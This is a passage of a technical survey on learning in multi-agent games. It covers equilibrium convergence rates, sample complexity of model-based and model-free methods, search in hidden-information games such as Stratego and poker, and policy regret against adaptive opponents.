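Players can approach equilibrium much faster if they see exact expected rewards and transition probabilities and do not need low regret. In *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, Yorulmaz and Basar (2025) run the cautious version of Optimistic Hedge at every state and step, and update the value estimates as learning proceeds. After T rounds, the error is of order (log T)/T, and it grows as log²A with the number of actions A.

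The best earlier rate for coarse correlated equilibrium, from Weichao Mao and colleagues in 2024, was log⁵T/T. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.5 after a million rounds, compared with about 0.00001 for the newer rate. For correlated equilibrium, Mao and colleagues had already achieved log T/T, but with a factor of $A^{2.5}$. The method of Yorulmaz and Basar builds its output from the learning history, much as V-learning does, and the players need a shared random seed, so it does not contradict the hardness results for independent learners.

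### Zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games are easier because each state has a single value. If the estimated values of the next states are all off by at most δ, the discounted value of the current state is off by at most γδ, where γ is the discount factor. Repeated updates therefore shrink the error. In a general-sum game, different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, and a small change in the estimates can make play jump from one equilibrium to another.

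Decentralised Q-learning, which Muhammed Sayin and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses this property without requiring players to see each other's actions. Each player estimates the value of its own actions in every state and usually chooses those with high estimates. It updates its estimates of the states' values much more slowly. While these state estimates hardly change, each state resembles a fixed zero-sum game, and the players have time to approach its equilibrium. The players' policies and value estimates approach those of a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

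Actor-dual-critic dynamics, from 2026, also work at two speeds, with a fast critic that follows the payoffs and a slow one that estimates long-run values. The dynamics converge to approximate equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and in games where all players receive the same reward.

A player who knows the rules can compute values instead of estimating them from payoffs. In 2026, OpenAI published a quasi-polynomial algorithm for stochastic games with known rules.

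## Does estimating a model of the game save data?

A player who doesn't know the rules of a Markov game can estimate them from play, then compute a strategy as if the estimates were correct. This might save data because old observations stay useful. Suppose a player sees state X lead to state Y early in training, when it still knows little about the value of Y. A model-based learner counts the transition and uses it again whenever its estimate for Y improves. A Q-learner mixes its current guess for Y into its estimate for X and discards the observation, so it has to visit X again to correct that estimate.

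Estimating a model also takes a lot of data, because transitions depend on every player's action and the learner must try each joint action many times. With ten actions each, two players have 100 joint actions in every state and six players have a million.

The bounds below apply to games small enough to represent with tables. They count steps of play instead of episodes (an episode has H steps), omit constant and logarithmic factors, and assume rewards between 0 and 1 at each step.

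### A model-based learner

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, introduced Optimistic Nash Value Iteration (Nash-VI) for two-player zero-sum games. For every step h, state s and pair of actions (a, b), the program counts how often the players chose that pair and which states followed. It estimates the transition probabilities as

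$$\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)=\frac{N_h(s,a,b,s')}{N_h(s,a,b)} .$$

Liu and colleagues assume that rewards are not random, so a single visit reveals the reward. If rewards were random, a program could average them in the same way as transitions.

Before each episode, the program works backwards from the last step and computes an optimistic and a pessimistic value for every pair of actions:

$$\begin{aligned}
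\overline Q_h(s,a,b)&=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\overline V_{h+1}(s')+g+\beta,\\
\underline Q_h(s,a,b)&=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\underline V_{h+1}(s')-g-\beta .
\end{aligned}$$

The bonus β allows for sampling error and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. The bonus g is the expected gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values of the next state, multiplied by a constant divided by H.

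Suppose H = 3, and a pair of actions at step 2 earned a reward of 0.2 and led to state X in 70 of 100 visits and to Y in the other 30. The value of X is between 0.7 and 0.9, and the value of Y is between 0.1 and 0.5. The reward plus the average next-state value, weighted by these frequencies, is 0.72 using the lower bounds and 0.98 using the upper bounds. The expected gap is 0.26, so g is about 0.09 if the constant is 1. With β = 0.1, the program subtracts g + β from the lower sum and adds it to the upper sum, so its bounds on the pair's value are 0.53 and 1.17.

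Each state now has two payoff tables. The row player uses the optimistic one, and the column player, who wants low payoffs, uses the pessimistic one. Because the tables differ, this stage game is not zero-sum, and finding its Nash equilibrium could be intractable. Nash-VI instead uses linear programming to find a coarse correlated equilibrium. The equilibrium's expected payoffs in the two tables become the state's optimistic and pessimistic values, which Nash-VI uses to compute the tables for the previous step.

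The players then play one episode with the resulting joint policy, and the program updates its counts. After training, it selects the policy with the smallest gap between the two values of the starting state. Each player keeps only its own action probabilities from that policy. When the gap is small, the two tables nearly agree, the stage games are almost zero-sum, and these separate strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

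Nash-VI needs about H⁴SAB/ε² steps to find an ε-Nash equilibrium when the two players have A and B actions. An earlier model-based method needed HS times as many. It used a bonus about √S times larger to allow for the estimated values and probabilities coming from the same data. In Nash-VI, the bonus g covers part of the resulting error and widens the gap by a factor of only about 1 + 1/H at each step, which compounds to a constant factor over H steps. Nash-VI also bases β on the observed variance of the next state's value instead of the worst case, which saves the factor of H. These savings apply in full only when ε is below about 1/S. For larger ε, another term, H⁴S²AB/ε, dominates.

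### Getting more from old data without a model

Nash Q-learning, a model-free method from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, keeps a value for every pair of actions but no transition counts. It needs about H⁶SAB/ε² steps, H² times as many as Nash-VI. To avoid relying on outdated values, it gives most of the weight to roughly the latest 1/H of its visits, so in a ten-step game it largely ignores the oldest nine tenths of its data.

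Feng, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, removed the factor of H² with a technique from single-player reinforcement learning. It splits the next state's value into a reference value, which hardly changes, and the difference between the current value and the reference:

$$\text{average of }\overline V\;\approx\;\underbrace{\text{average of }V^{\text{ref}}}_{\text{all visits}}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{average of }(\overline V-V^{\text{ref}})}_{\text{recent visits}} .$$

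Suppose a pair of actions leads equally often to states worth 3 and 7, and the players have tried it 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the next value is 2, so an average over the latest 100 visits has a typical error of 2/√100 = 0.2. Now suppose the reference is within 0.1 of the current values. Its average over all 1,000 visits has a typical error of about 2/√1000 = 0.06. The average difference between the current values and the reference over the latest 100 visits adds at most 0.01.

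With one player, the learner's optimistic values only fall, so the latest one is the best reference. In a game, they can rise again when the linear program selects a different equilibrium. Feng and colleagues' references are therefore the optimistic and pessimistic values that have been closest together so far.

Their method matches Nash-VI's bound of H⁴SAB/ε², but only after a very large number of steps. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) puts this threshold at S⁶A⁴B⁴H²⁸, or 10⁴² steps when H, S, A and B all equal 10. The paper's own method, ME-Nash-QL, fixes its reference values earlier and lowers the threshold to SABH¹⁰, or 10¹³ steps in the same example. By then the error would already be about 0.001. Nash-VI's threshold is S³ABH⁴, or 10⁹ steps, and exceeds ME-Nash-QL's only when S is greater than H³. The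 paper gives Go as a game that meets this condition, but by its count Go has about 2³⁶¹ states, so any bound proportional to S is too large to be useful.

So model-free methods have closed the gap in H for very accurate solutions, but not when data are scarce. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that with one player, model-based methods are statistically optimal even with very little data. Even in this setting, it is unknown whether model-free methods can match them while still using less memory.

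### Learning from a simulator

A simulator that can start from any state removes the need to explore. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, study the simplest way to use one. They query every state and pair of actions equally often, estimate the transition probabilities, and solve the estimated game. For a discounted game with discount factor γ, this takes

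$$\frac{SAB}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

queries. Here 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. Its exponent is 3 instead of 4 because the transition probabilities are the same at every step, so the learner needs one table instead of H. To obtain equilibrium policies at this rate, and not just the value of the game, the proof requires a solver whose answer changes smoothly with the estimates. Adding an entropy penalty to each stage game is enough.

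*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the product AB with the sum A + B. Its method, Q-FTRL, starts at the last step. In each round, for each state and each of a player's own actions, it draws the opponents' actions from their current policies and queries the simulator once. It then updates the estimated values of the player's actions and uses exponential weights to update the player's policy. After many rounds, it fixes the values for that step and moves one step earlier.

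Q-FTRL never estimates the value of a joint action, so the data it needs does not grow with the product of the players' action counts. It also avoids outdated values, because it finishes estimating the values of later steps before it starts learning at earlier ones. Players who learn from ordinary play cannot work in this order without wasting data, because they must pass through the early steps to reach the late ones.

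### The bounds side by side

The last column of the table uses H = S = A = B = 10 and ε = 0.1, with γ = 0.9 in discounted games. Each simulator query counts as a step.

| Method | Data | Steps for an ε-Nash equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-VI (model-based) | Play | H⁴SAB/ε² | 10⁹ |
| Nash Q-learning (model-free) | Play | H⁶SAB/ε² | 10¹¹ |
| V-learning (model-free) | Play | H⁶S·max(A, B)/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
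| Variance-reduced Q-learning (model-free) | Play | H⁴SAB/ε² | Bound starts at 10⁴² |
| ME-Nash-QL (model-free) | Play | H⁴SAB/ε² | Bound starts at 10¹³ |
| Q-FTRL (model-free) | Simulator | H⁴S(A + B)/ε² | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Lower bound | Either | H⁴S·max(A, B)/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Model-based, discounted | Simulator | SAB/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 10⁸ |
| Lower bound, discounted | Simulator | S(A + B)/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 2 × 10⁷ |

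In this example, estimating a model saves data, since Nash-VI's bound is a tenth of V-learning's. In general, Nash-VI's bound is smaller if ε is small and at least one player has fewer than about H² actions.

For more than two players, or for general-sum games, Liu and colleagues' proof loses some of its savings, and the number of joint actions is the product of all the players' numbers of actions $A_i$. The next table gives the steps needed for a coarse correlated equilibrium, with the same values of H, S and ε and ten actions per player:

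| Method | Steps | Two players | Six players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-VI for many players | H⁵S²·∏Aᵢ/ε² | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ |
| V-learning | H⁶S·max Aᵢ/ε² | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Q-FTRL, with a simulator | H⁴S·∑Aᵢ/ε² | 2 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁸ |
| Lower bound | H⁴S·max Aᵢ/ε² | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |

With six players, the model-based bound is 100,000 times V-learning's. The many-player version of ME-Nash-QL is model-free, but its bound also contains the product of the players' action counts, because it keeps a value for every joint action. The many-player version of Nash-VI uses more data than V-learning, but it can also find a Nash equilibrium if there is enough computing power to solve a general-sum stage game at every state.

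No method in either table that uses ordinary play alone combines V-learning's dependence on the number of actions with Nash-VI's dependence on H. Feng and colleagues attribute one of V-learning's two extra factors of H to its bandit algorithm, and suggest that reference values might remove the other.

### Memory, computation and what players must see

Nash-VI stores a count for every combination of step, state, joint action and next state, or S²ABH numbers, which is 100,000 in the two-player example. With six players, it would store a billion. ME-Nash-QL stores only SABH numbers, or 10,000 with two players. V-learning's bandit algorithms store about 2,000 numbers during learning, but using the output policy usually also requires the whole learning history, which grows with every step of play.

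Nash-VI also does the most computation. Before each episode, it solves a linear program for every state and step, which is 100 programs in the example. ME-Nash-QL solves one only for each state the players visit, or ten per episode. V-learning solves no linear programs and only makes a small update to one bandit algorithm per player at each step.

Every method that keeps values for joint actions requires observing the opponents' actions. Nash-VI also requires the players to draw their actions jointly during training, so it suits a central program that controls both sides. But unlike V-learning, it guarantees a rate of improvement for the policies used during training, with a total exploitability over T steps of at most order $\sqrt{H^2SABT}$.

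*Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) improves on Tian and colleagues' algorithm for a player who cannot see its opponent's actions. After K episodes, the total shortfall from the value of a zero-sum game is of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, whereas the earlier bound grew as $K^{2/3}$. After a million episodes, $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt K$ is 1,000. The new bound has the best possible dependence on A and K. However, the algorithm is impractical for large games because its list of candidate value functions grows exponentially with S. It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate.

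### When the rewards change

A model is most useful when the rewards change but the transitions stay the same, for example when a designer keeps adjusting a robot's task. Liu and colleagues' VI-Zero explores without rewards. It has both players choose the joint action whose consequences are most uncertain, and it keeps an estimate of the transition probabilities. Any solver can then use that estimate to find an equilibrium for each set of rewards.

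This takes about H⁵SAB/ε² steps, and the number of reward functions adds only a logarithmic factor. In the two-player example, that is 10¹⁰ steps, the same as one run of V-learning or ten runs of Nash-VI. VI-Zero therefore needs less data than V-learning once there are about two reward functions, and less than Nash-VI once there are more than about ten.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner who samples before knowing the rewards needs at least order SAB/((1 − γ)³ε²) queries, so the product AB is unavoidable for this task. Their simple model-based method achieves this bound. Rewards chosen later could make the answer depend on any one of the joint actions, so the learner must have sampled all of them well. A learner who knows the rewards in advance can concentrate on the actions that matter, which is why Q-FTRL's query count grows with A + B instead of AB. With one player, the lower bounds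 with and without known rewards are the same, so this advantage appears only in games.

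## Does search with a model beat a learned policy alone?

A model also helps during play, because a program can use it to search ahead before each move instead of playing straight from a policy it learned beforehand. Such search helped make programs superhuman at chess and Go. Search is much harder in games with hidden information, where the value of a position depends on what the players believe. In Stratego, a learned policy with almost no search reached expert level in 2022. The first program to beat the best human Stratego player searches before every move, but the tests reported with it suggest most of its strength comes from the learned policy.

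### Why hidden information makes search hard

In chess, a program can assign each position a value and choose the move that leads to the highest one. This fails in the two-by-two game, even if the program knows the equilibrium values. Suppose the row player moves first and the column player answers without seeing the choice. At equilibrium, the positions after Top and Bottom are both worth 1/5 to the row player, so the program cannot tell from these values that the row player should choose Top two times in five. If it breaks the tie by always choosing Top, the column player can switch to Right, and the position after Top is then worth −1.

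So the value after Top depends on how often the row player would have chosen Bottom. Card games have the same problem. In Kuhn poker, suppose player 1 has the Queen, has checked and faces a bet. Player 2 always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack with probability b. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, so on average it earns

$$\frac{2b-2}{1+b},$$

while folding earns −1. Calling is better only if b is above 1/3. Even when player 2 really has the King, player 1's best decision depends on what player 2 would have done with the Jack.

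A program that recalculates its strategy during a game must also avoid giving the opponent new ways to exploit it. Suppose a poker program replaces its planned responses to a large bet with the ones that do best against the hands the opponent is likely to hold. An opponent who anticipates this can start making large bets with other hands. To be safe, the new responses must leave the opponent no better off with any hand than the old plan did.

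### CFR inside the search

Two programs overcame these problems in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and both beat professional players. Libratus started from a coarse Monte Carlo CFR strategy and recalculated the later part of each hand in more detail during play, subject to the safety condition above. DeepStack had no complete strategy and instead ran CFR a few moves ahead before each action. It estimated the values beyond that point with neural networks trained on millions of random poker situations.

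ReBeL, which Noam Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains its network through self-play with search, as AlphaZero does. It replaces positions with public belief states. A public belief state lists the probability of every hand each player might hold, given the public events and the players' strategies. In the two-by-two game, the only hidden fact after the row player's move is which row it chose, so the belief state is the probability p of Top. If the column player answers as well as it can, the value of this belief state to the row player is

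$$V(p)=\min(3p-1,\;1-2p).$$

This function peaks at p = 2/5, as in the original solution of the game. It shows what the row player should do, which the separate values of Top and Bottom do not.

ReBeL searches for the peak by minimising regret. At p = 1/2, the column player's best response is Right, which makes Top worth −1 and Bottom worth 1, so regret minimisation lowers p. When p falls below 2/5, the best response becomes Left, and regret minimisation raises p again. The average of p approaches 2/5, for the same reason as in the proof of the minimax theorem.

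In poker, ReBeL searches the next few actions and uses a network to estimate the value of every possible hand at the edge of the search. Each CFR iteration changes the strategies and therefore the beliefs at the edge, so the program must rerun the network each time. The network trains on the values that the search finds. Self-play then moves to one of the belief states at the edge and searches again from there. Brown and colleagues proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if the network is accurate and the search runs for long enough. ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands.

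Student of Games, which Martin Schmid and others at DeepMind introduced in 2021, grows its search tree by alternating between running CFR on the current tree and adding positions that look promising according to the search and a learned policy. The same program can also play games without hidden information, such as chess and Go, because the beliefs are then trivial. It beat the strongest openly available poker program and the best earlier program for Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden player. At chess and Go it was weaker than AlphaZero, which specialises in games without hidden information.

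These methods need a manageable list of what each player might be hiding. A Texas hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands, while a Stratego player can arrange their pieces in more than 10³³ ways (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*). DeepMind (2022) gives the length of the game as another obstacle, since a player often needs hundreds of moves to win.

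### DeepNash plays Stratego from a learned policy

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until the piece fights. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained DeepNash by self-play, using reward transformation and NeuRD. Its neural network receives the player's own pieces, what the rules imply about the opponent's pieces and the last 40 moves. The network outputs probabilities for the next move without estimating how the opponent is likely to have arranged its pieces. Training took 7.21 million updates of 768 games each, about 5.5 billion games in total, on 1,024 nodes of Google's AI chips.

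A softmax policy never gives a legal move zero probability, which matters in such long games. If a player blunders with probability 0.001 on each move, it has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 moves. An opponent can make harmless moves and wait for a blunder. DeepNash therefore drops moves with a probability below 3% and rounds the remaining probabilities.

DeepNash also does a small amount of search. It looks two steps ahead and rejects a move if even an optimistic estimate of the result is clearly worse than the current position. This check affected less than 1.5% of its turns against people and did not significantly improve its results against a copy of DeepNash without the check. DeepNash's strength therefore comes almost entirely from its learned policy.

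DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon, placing it third in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings. Karl Tuyls, one of its designers, concluded that Stratego "does not require search techniques to solve it", according to Slashdot's *DeepMind AI Topples Experts at Complex Game Stratego*.

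That conclusion was too strong. Two players ranked above DeepNash, and the opposition may have been weaker than it looked. Perolat and colleagues describe Gravon as the largest Stratego site, with some of the strongest players. Sokota and colleagues reply that most players had left by then, and that the final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly.

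### How Ataraxos learns

Ataraxos combines a learned policy with search. Its preprint appeared in November 2025, and *Nature* published the work on September 30, 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*). One network chooses the starting arrangement and another chooses the moves. Both learn by self-play from random initial policies, without data from human games.

The move network's update is PPO with the two penalties of magnetic mirror descent. In training iteration n, it maximises

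$$\text{clipped PPO objective}\;-\;0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\;-\;\frac{0.05}{n^{0.3}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho).$$

Here π is the new policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the one that played the games. The magnet ρ picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Over roughly 42,000 training iterations, the coefficient of the last penalty falls from 0.05 to about 0.002. The learning rate falls from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

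A strong pull towards the magnet stops play from cycling even when the policy changes quickly, so Ataraxos can learn fast while it is still weak. As the policy gets stronger, the pull has to weaken to avoid keeping it too random, and the step size has to shrink as well. The convergence theorem for magnetic mirror descent likewise ties the largest permitted step size to the strength of the pull. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the penalties too quickly produced rapid early gains but left the policy too predictable to keep learning and often easy to exploit, while reducing them too slowly left it weak. DeepNash instead keeps the penalty's strength constant and moves the reference policy.

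Ataraxos learns only from moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. It discards the rest, at least three quarters of the moves in each iteration, which made iterations about 2.5 times faster and improved learning per move played. Sokota and colleagues tried generating the training games with search, as AlphaZero and ReBeL do, but the methods they tried were too slow to be worthwhile. Training is therefore model-free, although it relies on a fast simulator that handles about ten million moves per second on one GPU.

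### How Ataraxos searches

After training the policy, Sokota and colleagues trained a belief network on its self-play games. This network looks at the visible moves and predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, so it can sample plausible arrangements without listing all of them. Before each move, Ataraxos

1. samples about 1,000/m arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, where m is the number of legal moves;
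2. tries each legal move in every sampled arrangement and lets the move network play both sides, for 40 moves in total;
3. averages the network's value estimates of the final positions to get a value $\hat q(a)$ for each move a;
4. adjusts the policy's probabilities and draws a move from the result.

With 25 legal moves, for example, Ataraxos samples 40 arrangements and simulates 1,000 continuations. The adjustment is a single step of magnetic mirror descent:

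$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a)\;\propto\;\Big[\pi(a)^{0.02}\,\rho(a)^{0.002}\,e^{\hat q(a)}\Big]^{1/0.022}.$$

Suppose a player has two legal moves. The policy plays them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the magnet ρ gives them equal probability. If the search estimates that the second move is better by 0.02, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, that move's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.53. An estimated advantage of 0.1 would raise it to 0.98.

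The search estimates what one more training update would do at the current position, whereas CFR would try to solve the rest of the game. Its step size is η = 50, far above the 0.002 that the convergence theorem would allow for this penalty and payoff range. Repeating such large steps could make learning unstable, but the search takes only one. Sokota and colleagues add that this step affects the policy at only one position, and that 1,000 simulations give more accurate values than training does.

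The belief network and the simulations both assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, so the search improves the self-play policy instead of adapting to the actual opponent. The belief network could be unreliable in positions that arise only because people play differently from Ataraxos. To reduce this risk, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network during training, a standard way to help it generalise.

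### The match against Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85% if draws count as half a win. Niemeijer knew that its strategy would not change between games, and he received a bonus for each win or draw, so he had the opportunity and a reason to look for weaknesses. At the world championship in August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

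DeepNash needed far more training to reach its level:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play games** | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| **Hardware** | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, then 4 GPUs for four days |
| **Estimated cost** | $3 million to $4.5 million | Less than $8,000 |

Sokota and colleagues estimated DeepNash's cost from 2025 prices and a DeepNash designer's recollection of how long training took. DeepNash and Ataraxos never played each other. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The evidence that Ataraxos is stronger is therefore indirect, though Ataraxos faced clearly better opponents than DeepNash did.

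A match against people also does not measure exploitability. Perolat and colleagues note that finding a best response in Stratego is computationally intractable, and a person cannot be expected to find one in 20 games. Even a superhuman program can be exploitable. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the new program.

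According to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), the approach also beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a version with fewer pieces, and the best programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu. It learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game, as well.

### How much does the search add?

Sokota and colleagues measured the value of search by changing its settings while keeping the trained policy the same. They rated the results in Elo, a scale on which a lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76%:

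| Search before each move | Elo | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 2095 | 0.004 |
| 200 continuations, 10 moves deep | 2169 | 0.26 |
| 200 continuations, 40 moves deep | 2189 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 continuations, 10 moves deep | 2189 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 continuations, 40 moves deep (used in the match) | 2218 | 1.26 |
| Match settings, without the pull towards the magnet | 2174 | 1.26 |
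| Match settings, without the pull towards the policy | 1733 | 1.26 |

In Stratego, search adds 123 rating points, which predicts a score of 67% against the policy alone. The quickest search adds 74. The advantage in direct play could be smaller, because the ratings come from games against a fixed reference opponent, and Sokota and colleagues warn that the game's randomness can shrink the gap between two players when they play each other.

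The last row shows that search can also do great harm. Without the pull towards the policy, the program plays 362 points worse than with no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then overfits to peculiarities of the move network, which plays both sides in the simulations. In the example with two moves, the formula would now turn an estimated advantage of 0.02 into a probability of more than 0.9999 for the second move, although an advantage that small could easily be a sampling error.

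Even without search, Ataraxos would probably have been the favourite against Niemeijer. Its score of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Without the 123 points from search, its expected score would be about 74%. This estimate is rough, because twenty games are too few for precision and search may be worth more or less against people than against the reference opponent.

The contribution of each part of training is less clear. Sokota and colleagues trained versions with some parts removed, once each. Training without multiple GPUs made the policy substantially weaker, and combining this with random starting arrangements made it improve much less over time. Keeping all the moves as training data slowed learning. They did not test the shrinking penalties and step sizes, which they consider their main innovation, in these runs, so it is unknown how much those help.

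A more recent program suggests that a good policy can sometimes be enough without search. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used ordinary policy gradients to train a policy for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It also ranked first every week during two months on the public ladder. Training only on the moves with the largest advantages halved the time each iteration took; this technique also saved time for Ataraxos.

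### Fog-of-war chess and learned models

Search has also succeeded in dark chess, or fog-of-war chess, where each player sees only part of the board. Search is difficult in this game because the players have little common knowledge. White considers many positions possible. In each of them, Black would consider other positions possible, and in each of those White would consider still more. A search based on public belief states must include every position in this chain. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, present Obscuro, which includes only a limited part of the chain. It played significantly better than the previous best program and the best human players. Sokota and colleagues suggest adding such techniques to Ataraxos, because its single update limits how much it can gain from more thinking time.

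All these programs search with exact rules, and Ataraxos has to model only the opponent's hidden pieces. Many practical problems have no simulator. DeepMind's MuZero showed in 2019 that a program can learn a model from experience and search with it in games without hidden information, such as chess and Go. In 2025, Ondřej Kubíček and Viliam Lisý extended this idea to games with hidden information with a method called LAMIR. It learns a simplified model from play, grouping similar situations so that each search stays small enough for principled look-ahead methods. The model recovered the exact structure of the game when it had enough capacity, and searching with it still improved pre-trained players when less capacity made it only approximate, even in large games.

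## Is low regret enough when other players react to the learner?

A player can have no regret and still do much worse than it could have, because regret doesn't account for how the other players would have reacted to different moves.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
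| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Suppose the column player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the row player's previous move. Over 100 rounds, a row player who always defects earns 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 and has zero external regret, because defecting was the better reply to each of the column player's moves. A row player who always cooperates earns 60, almost three times as much, but has a higher external regret of 40, because defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 100.

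### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that external regret relies on an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the player's real moves while the player secretly makes others. They propose policy regret instead. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the payoff in round t after the player has taken actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. Written with payoffs instead of losses, policy regret is

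$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a,\dots,a)\;-\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big].$$

The first sum is what the player would have earned by taking action a from the start, with the opponent reacting to those actions. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting has a policy regret of 60 − 20.8 = 39.2, and always cooperating has none.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose the player has two actions, and the opponent singles out whichever one the player is more likely to take first. If the player takes that action in the first round, it receives 0 in every later round. Otherwise, it receives 1 in each. The player therefore receives 0 in every later round with probability at least 1/2, although starting with the other action would have earned it 1 a round. Its external regret is still zero, because its actions after the first round don't affect its reward.

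Low policy regret is possible if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues have the player repeat each action for a block of rounds and give the block's average payoff to an ordinary bandit algorithm. Only the payoffs in the first m rounds of a block depend on what the player did before that block. If the bandit algorithm is Exp3, policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. For two actions and m = 1, which covers tit-for-tat, the blocks are about 47 rounds long when the game lasts a million rounds. Against tit-for-tat, the average payoff is then at least 0.58 in a block of cooperation and at most 0.22 in a block of defection, so the algorithm learns to cooperate.

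A player sometimes cannot keep both external regret and policy regret low. To earn close to 0.6 a round against tit-for-tat, it must almost always cooperate, which gives it an external regret of about 0.4 a round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that a player can keep both low when its opponents are also learners whose strategies hardly depend on the most recent moves.

Policy regret still compares the player only with fixed actions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) also compares the player with strategies that react to the history of play. Under this measure, two players who both use tit-for-tat have a total regret of at most 0.4, however long the game lasts, because the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round.

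This stronger measure requires more restrictions. Liu and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to T if the comparison strategies may change quickly, or if either they or the opponents have perfect memory. They offer three algorithms:

- The first assumes access to a solver for a non-convex optimisation problem that may be intractable.
- The second uses gradient steps and considers deviations in one round at a time. With two players, its theorem lets the history change the probability of any action by a factor of at most 8/7. An opponent who cooperates half the time after one history could cooperate at most 56% of the time after another, which rules out tit-for-tat.
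- The third allows tit-for-tat with occasional random moves, but requires opponents to change their strategies slowly. The learner must also see those strategies in full, including the replies to histories that never occurred, so it needs far more than its own rewards.

### Exploiting a known learner

An opponent who knows how a player learns can plan for that player's responses. The benchmark for the opponent's payoff is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by announcing a mixed strategy to which the follower plays a best response. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that the leader can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner that has no weakly dominated actions. The leader plays a slight variant of the Stackelberg strategy every round, and the learner finds the best response. With two or more learners,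 the leader may fall short of this value, according to *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), because the learners may settle on a correlated equilibrium that is worse for the leader.

Against many common algorithms the leader can do much better. Deng and colleagues use a game like this one, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
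| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The leader wants Bottom against Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the follower's best response is Middle.

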